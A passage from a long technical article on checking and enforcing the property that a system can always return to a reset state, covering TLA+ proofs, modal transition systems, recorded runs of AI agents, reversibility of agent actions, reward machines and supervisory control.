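| x = 0 and y < 17 | increases y by 1 |
| x = 0 and y > 17 | decreases y by 1 |

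The system allows all of these steps. From x = 3 and y = 20, for example, M brings x to 0 in three steps and then y to 17 in another three. In general, each M step lowers |x| + |y − 17| by 1, so the system cannot take M steps forever. Weak fairness for M ensures that the system doesn't stop early. It therefore reaches x = 0 and y = 17, where M allows no further step, and y stays at 17. This proves step 3.

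The original system can never stop, so it would have to move on from there. This doesn't matter, because it only needs to be able to reach y = 17 once after each finite beginning.

This proof does not work on model B, which has no step out of the cellar. If the helper action M includes such a step, it breaks the rule in step 1. If M does nothing in the cellar, the robot can stay there forever without violating FG[M], so the proof of step 3 fails. Skipping the rule is dangerous because an engineer who assumes GF home can "prove" that home is always possible in any system, including model B.

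#### What relative completeness promises

Lamport proves that the method is relatively complete: if "always possibly P" is true, his rules can prove it, provided that the engineer can

- express the starting states, the steps, P and the set of reachable states as formulas;
- prove every true formula about single steps;
- prove that the specification is machine closed.

His proof shows how to construct M in general. Let the distance of a state be the smallest number of steps in which the system can make P true. If P is always possible, every reachable state has a finite distance, and M consists of the steps that lower the distance by 1. A backward search from P finds the same distances round by round, but a formula can describe them for infinitely many states at once.

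Even with the theorem, the engineer has to find a usable M, and proving the facts about single steps may involve difficult arithmetic. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that the property is false. Lamport also knew of no practical way to compute the closure of an arbitrary temporal formula, so the method works best for specifications in the form above.

For a machine-closed specification, the distance also gives a simpler check. TLA+ has an operator ENABLED, which is true in a state when the system could take a given kind of step there. With it, the engineer can write the earlier condition on a distance function d, that the system can always lower d until it reaches its goal, as one formula:

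G(P ∨ ENABLED(N ∧ d′ < d)),

where d′ is the value of d after the step. For Lamport's example, d = |x| + |y − 17| works. The formula is an invariant, meaning that it only has to be true in each reachable state, so on a finite model the engineer can check it without any fairness conditions.

Lamport presents his method as one for proofs. For a finite model, he expects linear-time and branching-time specifications to produce the same transition system, and the same algorithm to work for both. The most important use he mentions is for real-time systems, in which time should always be able to advance. A model without this property might require a message to arrive within five seconds but also allow a state in which nobody can send it. The clock could then never pass five seconds, and any proof about later events would be worthless.

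Proofs of this kind may be getting easier to produce. Helwer writes in *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (ahelwer.ca, 2026) that TLA+ users have long been able to get perhaps 80% of the confidence of a full proof from model checking, with 20% of the effort. He thinks this trade-off may no longer hold, because automated theorem proving improved greatly in the summer of 2026, and proofs that systems are correct tend to need many tedious steps but little deep mathematics. The y = 17 proof fits that description once somebody has found M.

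### Will TLA+ get a reachability operator?

In the 2024 discussion where Wayne complained that inverted queries don't combine with "always", Helwer mentioned a proposal to add a REACHABLE feature to TLC, which would make the inversion unnecessary. As he described it, the feature was not originally meant to be a temporal operator, so it would not necessarily work inside "always". Igor Konnov thought it would be confusing to call such a thing an invariant. He often writes inverted invariants, which he calls "examples", and finds them useful for simple debugging.

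Even Wayne wasn't sure an operator was worth adding. He didn't know how it would interact with refinement, the TLA+ method of showing that a detailed design implements a more abstract one. In 2026 he noted that refinement doesn't preserve possibility properties, and model D is an example.

TLA+ can already express that an action is possible as the very next step. Zueck (2025), in *Checking that a specific path is always possible to take*, wanted to confirm that an interrupt could happen at any point in his model, and Helwer suggested checking that the interrupt is always ENABLED. This corresponds to AG EX in CTL. The reset property allows any number of steps to reach the reset state, so it needs something more, such as the function d.

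These discussions had not led to a built-in operator by February 2026, when Wayne wrote that TLA+ still didn't support possibility properties natively. The list of TLC settings on docs.tlapl.us has no entry for reachability, although parts of that page are unfinished. For now, TLA+ users have to choose among the methods above.

### Choosing a method

For a finite model, the return label is usually the best choice, because it needs no fairness conditions and the engineer can reuse it in other formulas. If the model is small and the tool supports strong fairness, checking GF home avoids the separate search. Lamport's method takes more thought, but it is the only one of the three that works in general for infinite systems.

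| Method | When to use it | What the engineer adds | What she checks | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return label | finite model whose state graph she can search | the label canReturn | G canReturn | false pass if she deletes steps and keeps the old label |
| Strong fairness | small finite model with few choices | a condition for every step where the system has a choice | GF home | false alarm if she uses weak fairness or the model is infinite |
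| Probabilities | finite model and a probabilistic checker | a positive probability for every step | GF home has probability 1 | false alarm if the model is infinite |
| Lamport's method | infinite model, or one too large to search | a helper action M and fairness conditions on it | a proof that P is true infinitely often | false pass if her assumptions exclude a finite beginning |
| Distance function | a model where she can say how far each state is from home | a function d | home is true or some step lowers d | false alarm if she chooses an unsuitable d |

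## Carrying the result over to the running system

A proof of the reset property applies to a model of the robot. The real robot runs on code written later, in a building that the model simplifies. An LTL guarantee carries over as long as every run of the real system matches a path of the model. The reset property also requires that the paths leading home in the model exist in the real system.

### When the implementation drops the way home

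Suppose an engineer has checked model A, where the robot can wait in the hall for any length of time and can always go back. The robot her team builds has a battery. It enters the hall with two units of charge, uses one for each step of waiting, and needs at least one to drive to the dock.

| State | Steps out |
|---|---|
| dock (labelled home) | hall-2 |
| hall-2 | dock, hall-1 |
| hall-1 | dock, hall-0 |
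| hall-0 | hall-0 |

Every trace of this robot is a trace of A, because on each trip the robot either returns after one or two steps in the hall or stays there forever, and A allows both. A has other traces too, since it also allows a return after three steps. The robot therefore keeps every LTL property of the design, by the trace-inclusion principle used in the deletion proof. But it loses the reset property, because it can reach hall-0 with a flat battery. A tester who compares the robot's logs with the design will find nothing wrong, because the design allows every log.

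A bisimulation between the robot and the design would be enough to carry the reset property over. The fault prevents one, because hall-0 would have to be paired with A's hall but has no step to match hall → dock. Bisimulation is a stronger condition than the engineer needs, though. If the programmer repairs the robot by making it drive home as soon as it has one unit left, which deletes hall-1 → hall-0, the reset property becomes true. The robot still isn't bisimilar to A, because it can no longer wait in hall-1.

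It is usually easier to prove directly that the implementation keeps the return steps, using the same kind of distance function that proves the reset property in a model. The engineer gives each implementation state the distance to the dock from the design state it stands for, so the dock gets 0 and the three hall states get 1. In the first version, hall-2 and hall-1 have a step that lowers the distance, but hall-0 doesn't. In the repaired version, every reachable hall state has such a step. If the code takes several small steps to carry out one design step, the proof can use a short path that lowers the distance instead of a single step.

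The design can also specify which steps programmers have to keep. *On the specification of modal systems* (2024) describes modal transition systems, in which a may step is one the system is allowed to have and a must step is one it is required to have. Every must step is also a may step. Refining such a design can remove may steps that are not must steps, or turn them into must steps.

In model A, the engineer would mark dock → hall and hall → dock as must steps and leave hall → hall as a may step. The repaired robot is then a correct refinement, but the first version isn't, because hall-0 lacks a required step. In general, if every state reachable by may steps has a path of must steps back home, every refinement of the design has the reset property. The refinement has to match each must step on that path, so it can return home from any state it reaches.

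### When merging states invents a way home

Engineers also simplify in the other direction, by merging many states of a real system into one state of the model. This can give the model a path back to the reset state that the real system doesn't have. For example, suppose a robot starts at the dock of the following site.

| State | Steps out |
|---|---|
| dock (labelled home) | yard |
| yard | east shed |
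| east shed | east shed |
| west shed | dock |

The robot gets stuck in the east shed after two steps. The west shed has a door to the dock, but the robot can never enter it. Now suppose the engineer merges the two sheds into one state. Under the usual rule, a merged state has a step wherever at least one of its members has one. The merged shed therefore has a step to itself, from the east shed, and a step to the dock, from the west shed. In the merged model the robot can go dock, yard, shed, dock, and AG EF home is true. At the real site, the robot cannot get home once it has left the dock.

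The usual rule is sound for LTL because every real path still appears in the merged model. But *Abstraction-based Model Checking using Modal Transition Systems*, by Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan, explains that traditional abstractions of this sort can prove only universal properties. The paper's framework can prove or disprove any formula of the modal mu-calculus, including ones that nest "some path" inside "all paths", as the reset property does.

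They again use may and must steps, this time to record what the merging leaves uncertain. A merged state has a may step to another if at least one of its members has a step into that other state, and a must step if every member does. At the site with the two sheds, dock → yard and yard → shed are must steps. The two steps out of the merged shed are may steps, because each comes from only one of the two original sheds.

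To prove AG EF home, the engineer has to follow every step that may exist for the AG part, but can use only steps that must exist for the EF part. To refute it, the engineer swaps the two kinds of steps.

| Goal | Steps to follow from the start | Steps to follow towards home |
|---|---|---|
| Prove AG EF home | may: every state they reach needs a way home | must: the way home has to be real |
| Refute AG EF home | must: the system can really get to the trap | may: not even an uncertain step leads home |

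For the merged site, the result is "unknown". The engineer cannot prove the property, because may steps reach the shed and no must step leads from there to the dock, and she cannot refute it either, because a may step does lead from the shed to the dock. *Abstract Model Repair* (2015), which uses a version of these models with labels on the states, also allows the check of a CTL formula to be undefined. The engineer then has to split the shed into its two members to see the trap.

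A tool that uses one kind of step for both halves of the property can give a false pass with either kind. With only may steps, it accepts the invented door to the dock, and with only must steps, it can miss a trap. Suppose the cellar is a trap, and the engineer merges two halls that each have a step to the dock. The cellar door is locked in one hall and open in the other. The step from the merged hall to the cellar is then only a may step, so a search along must steps never reaches the cellar, and the check passes.

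### What recorded runs can show

Sometimes nobody has a trustworthy model, only the system and testers' recorded runs. A run that gets home at step 40 proves that a return was possible at each of the 40 earlier moments. This is good evidence for EF home at those moments, but not at other moments that only look the same, as the hall and the cellar do in model B.

No finite set of runs from a black box can prove that return is always possible. If the longest run has N steps, a system with a hidden clock could behave identically for N steps and then lock up permanently. Runs that fail to return also cannot prove that return is impossible, since the robot may be idling, as it can in model A.

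#### SENTINEL

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, revised in 2026, built a system that applies both temporal logics to runs of this kind. They test household agents driven by large AI models, in three stages:

1. The model translates safety rules from English into LTL, and a program checks whether each formula is equivalent to a reference formula.
2. The model writes a high-level plan for a task, and a program checks the plan against the LTL rules.
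3. The agent acts in a simulated home, five times per task. A program merges the runs into a tree, in which runs with the same beginning share a branch, and checks the rules on the tree in CTL.

The rules fall into two classes. State invariants forbid a situation, such as a liquid next to electronics, at all times. Ordering constraints require one thing to follow another. For example, a stove that is on must eventually be turned off. The planning stage used 91 tasks in the VirtualHome simulator, and the last stage used 211 scenes in another simulator, AI2-THOR. The table gives percentages for the five language models that went through all three stages.

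| Model | Rules translated correctly | Plans both successful and safe | Runs both successful and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4 | 86.9 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4 | 87.7 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 76.3 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5 | 88.8 | 15.0 |

Zhan and colleagues say much of the drop between plans and runs comes from details of the low-level actions and from controllers with no built-in safety checks. In one of their examples, a robot carries a lit candle past a towel, which no high-level plan would show. The two columns come from different simulators and tasks, so they don't measure how much safety the agents lose in execution alone.

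The tree mainly makes the check faster. With 100 runs, checking the tree took 0.82 seconds on average, and checking the runs separately took 18 seconds. The tree doesn't let the checker find a new kind of fault, because rules of these two classes mean the same in LTL as in CTL with an A in front of each temporal operator.

A reset requirement would need an E as well. The main text of *SENTINEL* assigns E to reachability conditions, but an appendix explains that the team chose to implement only A. Suppose somebody added EF and treated the end of a recorded run as the existing AF check does, where "eventually" is false unless the condition already holds. EF home would then be true at the end of a run only if the run ended at home, so AG EF home and AG AF home would both be true of the tree exactly when every recorded run ended at home. The checker could not distinguish the reset property from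 the recurrence property. It would reject both a robot that was waiting in the hall when the recording stopped and one that was stuck in the cellar.

If all the runs in such a tree end at home, the tester knows that return was possible at every moment of those runs. If some end elsewhere, she can't tell from them whether return was possible. She can learn more from the same simulator by ending each run with an instruction to go home, or by reloading a saved state and trying several times to return from it. One success shows that return is possible from that state in the simulator. Repeated failures may only mean that the agent is bad at finding its way, since the branches of the tree come largely from the agent's own varying choices.

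Statistical testing gives only limited assurance. If five independent runs all end at home, the usual 95% confidence bound still allows a failure rate of about 45%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 successful runs, and even then it applies only while the agent behaves as it did in the test. Zhan and colleagues point out that such guarantees assume independent samples from a fixed process, whereas these agents' behaviour changes with the prompt, the sampling settings and the model version. They state that their own method "does not yield a formal safety guarantee" and can miss violations. Their caution seems right, and it applies even more to a reset requirement than to their invariants, because a single run can at least prove an invariant broken.

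### What counts as home for a software agent

A robot's home is a place, but for an agent that edits files, sends messages and pays bills, somebody has to decide which facts the label "home" covers. *Revisable by Design* (2026) splits an agent's state into its own context and beliefs, and the changes its actions have made to the outside world. Agent software can often save the first part and reload it later. The easiest choice is to let home mean only that the agent's memory matches a saved version. Every state can then reach home in one step, by reloading. This makes the property worthless, because AG EF home is true whatever the agent has done to the world.

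Such a reload can even do harm, because an agent that has forgotten a payment may make it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that an agent tends to word its requests slightly differently after a reload, so the outside service treats them as new. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers expose any rollback mechanism.

At the other extreme, home could be the exact starting state of the agent and the world together. AG EF home is then true if and only if every action the agent can reach is reversible. In classical planning, as *POLAR* (2026) recounts, an action is reversible if some sequence of actions afterwards restores the state before it. If every action is reversible, the agent can return to the start by undoing its actions one at a time, starting with the last. Conversely, if the agent can always get back to the start, it can undo any action by going to the start and then repeating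 the steps that led up to that action.

By this standard, one sent email is enough to make the property false. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- somebody recorded the earlier state in full;
- the agent, or whoever it acts for, can write that state back without another person's help;
- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

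The second condition specifies who must take each step on the path back to the reset state. The third rules out nearly everything an agent publishes or sends.

Returning to the exact starting state can also be the wrong goal. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had a later writer change another paragraph, and then restored the agent's saved copy. The restoration erased the later writer's work in all four versions of the test. In a database test, they undid the creation of a table by deleting it, which also erased a row somebody had added since. The database then looked just as it had before the agent started, so a check that compares only its contents with the starting contents would count this as a successful reset.

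Other people's reliance on a result raises the same problem. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that looks up three calendars, proposes some times, picks one and sends the invitations. The calendar data then turns out to be out of date. The software can roll back and repeat the lookup, but the invitations have already gone out and may be for a time that no correct lookup would propose. The system therefore blocks a local rollback when later work has already used the result, or when the rollback would cross an effect that the rules do not allow it to undo.

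In one of their tests, on the agent framework LangGraph, the framework's ordinary way of restoring a saved state failed every time, while their system recovered by repeating a single step. They also audited 47 recovery decisions and found no unsafe rollback among the 35 the system had allowed and no needless block among the 12 it had stopped. People had written and reviewed the rules about dependencies and effects beforehand, so the audit doesn't show how the system would do with rules that leave out a dependency. The tests also cover only failures that the software can observe.

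When Yang and colleagues' system blocks a local rollback, it reruns the whole task, which they call always safe. Rerunning is safe only if it doesn't repeat effects of the first run. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, discuss a tool call that fails when it might already have changed something outside the agent. Retrying the call could duplicate the change, so an agent with a good saved state may still have no acceptable next step. They also point out that a saved state can be unfit to resume from, for example because it contains an edit that failed a required check.

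A workable definition of home, between the two extremes, is a set of acceptable states, such as "every invoice has been paid once, every invitation refers to a real meeting, and nobody else's work is missing". Some irreversible actions still leave a way back to such a set. *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls an action compensatable when a second action can make up for it, as a cancellation message can for a mistaken notification. When a user asks for a rollback, the paper's system marks the effects it can't compensate automatically.

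The model must contain enough information to evaluate such a label. A CTL formula depends only on the current state, so the state must include a record of what others have added in order to evaluate "nobody else's work is missing". The agent must not be able to erase this record when it reloads its memory. For similar reasons, Zhang and Liu keep a log of past actions outside the part of the state that a rollback restores. A call with an unknown outcome needs two may steps, one to a state in which it took effect and one to a state in which it didn't, and the engineer has to find a path back to the reset state from both. Often the agent must first be able to find out whether the call took effect.

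### What a world model has to get right

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that a verifier should prove that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect the world. If the specification includes a reset requirement, LTL alone cannot express it. The specification's writers need a branching-time logic, or return labels that they recompute whenever the world model changes.

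The world model also has to be accurate about steps that nobody takes. Testing it against recorded runs checks only the steps the system took. If no agent has ever tried to reverse out of the east shed, the records fit a model with a back door as well as one without. For an invariant, a cautious modeller can add every step that might exist, and a proof on the larger model still holds for the system. For the reset property, the modeller has to include may steps for everything that might go wrong, but must steps only for returns that exist.

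Someone therefore has to test the return steps deliberately, in the setting where the agent will use them. Waghmare and Sufi found that reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple text box in their tests of Chromium and Firefox, but not in their test of Safari. They also keep a register that rates 536 agent tools by how well people can undo their effects. When one of them reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI help, the reviewer's rating matched the register's in only 75 cases. They don't treat this as a measure of accuracy, because the review wasn't independent and some of the differences came from unclear rules about what to count. Still, a modeller who took must steps straight from the register would be relying on ratings that Waghmare and Sufi describe as drafts.

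## Reward automata and policies that keep return possible

A reinforcement learning agent uses the rewards it collects to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. For a task with several stages, such as a robot fetching a parcel and bringing it to the dock, an engineer can write an LTL formula or a small automaton from which software computes the rewards. A reset requirement concerns what the robot could do, whereas these rewards depend on what it actually does, so no fixed reward of this kind can express the requirement in every environment.

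### From a formula to a policy

A reward automaton processes a run step by step and assigns rewards as it goes. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines a common kind called a reward machine. It has a finite set of machine states, including a start state. Each step the agent takes moves the machine to a next state, possibly the same one, and this move determines the reward. A discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

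In the six-state building from earlier, the lift leads to the hall, to the store and to a ramp that ends in the cellar. The robot starts at the dock and has to bring back a parcel from the store.

1. The engineer writes the task in LTL as F(store ∧ F home).
2. Software turns the formula into an automaton with the states "no parcel", "carrying" and "delivered". Entering the store moves it from "no parcel" to "carrying", and entering the dock then moves it to "delivered".
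3. Software combines the automaton with the MDP. Each state of this product is a pair, such as (lift, carrying). The policy needs the pair because the right move in the lift depends on whether the robot already has the parcel. Of the 18 possible pairs, the robot can reach 16.
4. The product pays 1 when the automaton moves to "delivered" and 0 for every other step.
5. An ordinary learning algorithm searches for a policy with a high expected reward.

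The fastest delivery takes six steps. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no discount on the first step, it is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The robot earns no reward after delivering the parcel, so it still scores 0.59 if it then drives into the cellar.

An engineer who wants the robot to keep coming home can use GF home instead. No single step completes this task, so its automaton has a marked state that a run must visit infinitely often, and the software can give a reward of 1 for each visit. This reward doesn't quite measure whether the formula is true. Subramani and colleagues score an LTL objective by the probability that the policy's run satisfies the formula, and a reward machine by its expected discounted reward. The table compares the two scores in model A for a robot that leaves the hall with a fixed probability at each step.

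| Chance of leaving the hall | Probability of GF home | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.74 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.009 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability jumps to 1 as soon as the robot has any chance of leaving, while the discounted reward rises gradually. Subramani and colleagues prove that the score from a reward machine always changes gradually with the policy, so LTL can express some rankings of policies that no reward machine can. Conversely, numerical rewards can put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment, but LTL cannot, because a formula is only true or false of a run.

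Despite these differences, both scores depend only on which runs the policy produces and how likely each one is.

### Same runs, opposite rankings

That dependence is enough to rule out the reset requirement. The following proof is original and uses two small environments. In both, the robot starts at the dock and can go to room A or room B. In either room it can choose "stay" or "back". The environments differ only in where "back" leads.

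| | "back" in room A | "back" in room B |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | to the dock | nowhere: the robot remains in B |
| Environment 2 | nowhere: the robot remains in A | to the dock |

Policy 1 goes to room A and stays there. Policy 2 goes to room B and stays there. Neither ever uses "back".

Suppose the robot must always be able to return to the dock. In environment 1, policy 1 meets this requirement and policy 2 doesn't, because room B is a trap. In environment 2, the reverse is true. A score that expresses the requirement therefore has to rank policy 1 higher in environment 1 and policy 2 higher in environment 2.

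But policy 1 produces the same run in both environments, starting at the dock and then staying in room A forever. Policy 2's run is also the same in both. Any score that depends only on runs therefore gives each policy the same number in both environments, so it ranks the two policies the same way in both. That ranking must be wrong in at least one of them.

For example, if the robot receives a reward of 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, every run is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so both policies score 10 in both environments. A higher reward in room A would rank the policies correctly in environment 1 but would favour the trap in environment 2.

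The proof covers LTL formulas, omega-regular automata and reward machines of any size. It also covers reward models trained on human ratings of recorded runs, if the raters saw only the recordings.

Exploration alone doesn't help. An agent that learns by trial and error will probably try "back" in both rooms and experience the difference. But its final score doesn't depend on that difference, so training doesn't favour the room with the way out.

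#### Judging only the best policy

A reward can work better if we require only that its best policy be acceptable. Suppose the robot earns 1 each time it arrives at the dock. The best policy goes back and forth between the dock and room A in environment 1, and between the dock and room B in environment 2. Both policies keep return possible, and both earn about 4.74.

This reward expresses the recurrence property, so the robot is no longer allowed to stay in a room forever, even one with a working exit. Policies 1 and 2 both earn 0, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to come back gets no reward for choosing the safer room.

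This is partly why Skalse and Abate want a reward to rank all policies correctly. They point out that an ordinary reward can express a task that consists of one desired policy, if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. In a complex environment, however, training often fails to find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

### Rewards that depend on what is possible

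Skalse and Abate's solution is a modal reward function, which takes the transition function as well as the state and action that an ordinary reward function takes. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, so the reward can depend on steps that the agent never takes.

One of their examples pays 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which the agent cannot reach its initial state. For the two rooms, consider a modal reward that takes away 1 for every step the robot begins in a trap state. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gives these totals:

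| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Environment 2 | −9 | 0 |

The ranking now reverses, as the requirement demands.

Skalse and Abate then ask when an ordinary reward can replace a modal one. They call the two contingently equivalent if they rank all policies the same way in one given environment, and robustly equivalent if they do so in every environment. A modal reward is vacuous if some ordinary reward is robustly equivalent to it, which means that its dependence on the environment makes no real difference. Their theorem has two halves:

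- for any modal reward and any one environment, some ordinary reward is contingently equivalent to it;
- unless the modal reward is vacuous, no ordinary reward is robustly equivalent to it.

The first half of the theorem holds because substituting the given environment's transition function into the modal reward leaves an ordinary reward. The second half follows from the definition of "vacuous". To apply the theorem to a particular task, we therefore have to show that the task isn't vacuous, and the two rooms show this for the reset requirement.

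#### Is a reward for one known environment enough?

Skalse and Abate think the first half has little practical value. They say that writing an ordinary reward for "you should always be able to return to the start state" would require listing by hand all the states from which return is possible. This is laborious and goes against the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let people specify tasks for environments they don't know.

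The labour of making the list is a weak objection when a finite model exists, because a backward search produces the list automatically. Engineers who train a robot in a simulator may have such a model or be able to extract one. If the simulator can only run forwards, somebody has to explore it first.

The objection about unknown environments is stronger, but it applies to every method. The two rooms look the same until somebody finds out where "back" leads, either from a model or by exploring. Without that information, no reward, formula or algorithm can correctly determine whether the requirement is met.

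The main danger of an ordinary reward is that it can go out of date. A reward that is correct for environment 1 favours the trap in environment 2, and nothing in the reward shows that it no longer fits. The engineer should therefore treat the rule "penalise states with no way home" as the specification and generate an ordinary reward from it for each new building.

#### What a comparison of 17 formalisms leaves open

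Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying what an agent should do, including ordinary rewards, LTL, reward machines and several kinds of multi-objective learning. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can. They concluded that none of the 17 is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

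In this comparison, one formalism is at least as expressive as another if it can match the other in every environment, even with a different specification for each. An engineer could reward the agent for reaching room A in environment 1 and room B in environment 2. The reset requirement causes trouble when one specification must work in both environments, which the comparison doesn't test.

All 17 formalisms fail on the two rooms if the same specification must be used for both. Fifteen of them depend only on the runs that a policy produces. The other two can assign any value or rank to a policy, even based on what it would do in states it never visits. This extra expressive power doesn't help, because the policies are also the same in both rooms and none of the 17 specifications takes as input the transition function, which determines whether return is possible.

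### Whose choices does E range over?

Once the robot has a policy, we have to decide whether the path home that E refers to may include actions the policy would never choose.

If the robot must follow its policy, and both the policy and the environment are deterministic, only one run remains. Each position on that run has only one path forward, so "some path from here gets home" means the same as "this run gets home now or later". AG EF home is therefore equivalent to GF home. In environment 1, policy 1 fails this check, even though the environment would allow the robot to return home at any time.

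The distinction also disappears when outcomes are random. A policy that depends only on the current state turns a finite MDP into a Markov chain, where the reset property is equivalent to GF home having probability 1.

Random exploration can hide the problem during training. Many learning algorithms occasionally pick a random action, so every available step has a positive probability. In a building without traps, the training policy therefore has the reset property. Once the engineer switches exploration off, a final policy that never goes back lacks this property, even though the building hasn't changed.

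For most purposes, E should therefore range over all actions still available to the agent or its operator, including those the policy doesn't choose. The forward search in the graph check then uses only the policy's actions, while the backward search uses all available actions.

| A ranges over | E ranges over | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| all available actions | all available actions | the building has no trap that the robot can reach |
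| the policy's actions | all available actions | the policy never enters a trap, but the robot may stay out |
| the policy's actions | the policy's actions | the robot keeps coming home, with probability 1 |
| the policy's actions | what the operator can cause | the operator can always get the robot home |

For the last row, the model has to include how the policy responds to the operator. If the operator can bring the robot home only by sending a recall signal, and the policy ignores that signal, there is no path home.

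### Adding the return label to the reward

If the engineer has a finite model, she can compute the label canReturn and use it in the reward automaton, which needs only two states. It starts in "safe" and moves to "trapped", incurring a penalty, when it reads a state without the label. The two rooms no longer cause a problem because room A has the label in environment 1 and room B has it in environment 2, so the labelled runs differ.

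She then has to choose the size of the penalty. Suppose that in environment 1, the task gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins in room B and 0.6 for each step that begins in room A. With a discount factor of 0.9, policy 2 gets a total discounted reward of 9 and policy 1 gets 5.4. A penalty for entering room B has to be larger than 3.6 to make policy 1 score higher. If somebody later doubles the task's rewards, a penalty of 4 will no longer be enough.

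Discounting also gives distant traps little weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 4 at the 101st step counts as about 0.0001 at the start, because 0.9¹⁰⁰ is about 0.00003. Even a small gain along the way can outweigh it.

Long-run average rewards avoid this problem. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step in a labelled state and 0 otherwise. No step leads from a trap state back to a labelled one, so the average is 1 on a run that never enters a trap and 0 on a run that does. The expected average is therefore the probability that the robot never gets trapped. Subramani and colleagues prove that average rewards cannot distinguish policies whose runs differ only for a limited time. This limitation doesn't matter here, because a robot that enters a trap stays in one forever.

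The engineer can also remove every action that might lead from a labelled state to an unlabelled one. The agent then learns its task with the remaining actions, and the engineer doesn't have to choose a penalty.

#### Learning which states allow a return

Without a model of the environment, the agent has to learn which states it can return to the start from. Skalse and Abate sketch a method in which the agent learns two sets of values at the same time, one for its actual task and one for an imaginary task that gives a reward of 1 whenever it enters the start state. A state's value in the second set is high if the agent could get back to the start from there quickly and reliably.

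They then multiply each task reward by tanh(V), where V is the return value of the next state. The function tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 as V grows, so the agent earns nothing in a state from which it cannot return.

In model A with a discount factor of 0.99, the hall has a return value of about 50 because the robot could go back and forth indefinitely, which makes the multiplier almost 1. In the cellar of model B, both the return value and the multiplier are 0. In these cases the method works almost like the return label.

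The method gives a different result if the door to the dock opens only once in a million attempts. The hall's return value is then about 0.0001, so the robot earns almost nothing there, although the reset property is still true. This may be what the engineer wants, since a return that takes a million attempts isn't much use. But the method then measures how easy it is to return, rather than whether it is possible.

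The formula also works only if task rewards are never negative. If the robot receives a reward of -1 at each step, the multiplier changes that to 0 in a trap, so the robot can increase its total reward by driving into the cellar. Subtracting a penalty for a low return value, instead of multiplying, would avoid this.

To learn the return values, the agent needs a rule such as Q-learning, which can estimate the value of going home while the agent is doing something else. Skalse and Abate expect the estimates to converge if the agent keeps exploring every part of the environment, but they worry that it will spend most of its time on states that matter for the task and learn too little about the ways home. Traps are also a problem, because the robot has to enter the cellar to learn from experience that it has no exit. That is harmless in a simulator that can restart, but not in a real building.

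They didn't implement or test the method, and presented it only to show that learning such tasks is feasible. As another starting point, they suggest 2020 work by Wang and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning to estimate whether PCTL formulas are true in an MDP.

### Penalising lost options

An engineer can penalise the agent for making any state unreachable, without naming a home state. Skalse and Abate include such methods, from work on side effects by Krakovna and others, among the existing algorithms that solve certain modal tasks.

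In the simplest version, the penalty is the share of states that the agent can no longer reach. In the six-state building, the robot can reach all six states from the lift. From the ramp it can reach only the ramp and the cellar, so the penalty for driving onto the ramp is 4/6. The robot is penalized for entering the trap even though nobody has specified that the dock is important.

An average over all states is a poor measure of whether a reset requirement is met. Suppose a building has 10,000 places, and the dock has a door that locks behind the robot as it leaves. The robot loses access to only one place in 10,000, so the penalty is tiny, even though the robot can never return to the dock. The engineer would have to give the dock a much larger weight than the other places.

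The penalty can also be too strict. A robot that uses up a disposable battery can never again reach a state in which the battery is full, so the penalty applies even if the robot can still drive home. If an engineer knows which states count as home, the return label fits the requirement better. It also takes only one backward search to compute, while the exact penalty takes a search for each state in the model.

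### Supervisors that remove as little as possible

The return label has a weakness when outcomes are random. Suppose the hall leads to a ledge, where the robot can choose "wait" or "jump". Half the jumps land in the hall and the other half in the cellar. The ledge has the label canReturn because a path leads home from it, but to take that path the robot must jump and risk landing in the cellar.

If the requirement is a safe return, the engineer has to repeat the search. She removes "jump" because it may lead to an unlabelled state. A new backward search no longer reaches the ledge, so she also removes the action that leads there. She repeats these steps until nothing changes.

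This is essentially how supervisory control works. The field, which Ramadge and Wonham founded in the 1980s, studies how to restrict a machine, called the plant, so that it behaves correctly. A supervisor can disable controllable events but not uncontrollable ones, such as breakdowns. One common goal is nonblockingness, which *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) defines as being able to reach a marked state from every reachable state. This is the reset property, with "marked" in place of "home".

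A good supervisor is also maximally permissive, meaning it disables an event only if every nonblocking supervisor must disable it too. In the six-state building, the result depends on which steps the supervisor can disable.

- If the robot chooses where to go from the lift, the supervisor disables only lift → ramp. The robot can still use the dock, the hall, the lift and the store.
- If the lift sometimes rolls onto the ramp by itself, the supervisor cannot disable that step. It has to keep the robot out of the lift by disabling hall → lift, so the robot can use only the dock and the hall.

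*Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) gives an algorithm for supervisors that can also force certain events. If the supervisor can make the robot leave the lift before it rolls, the robot can use the lift and the store again.

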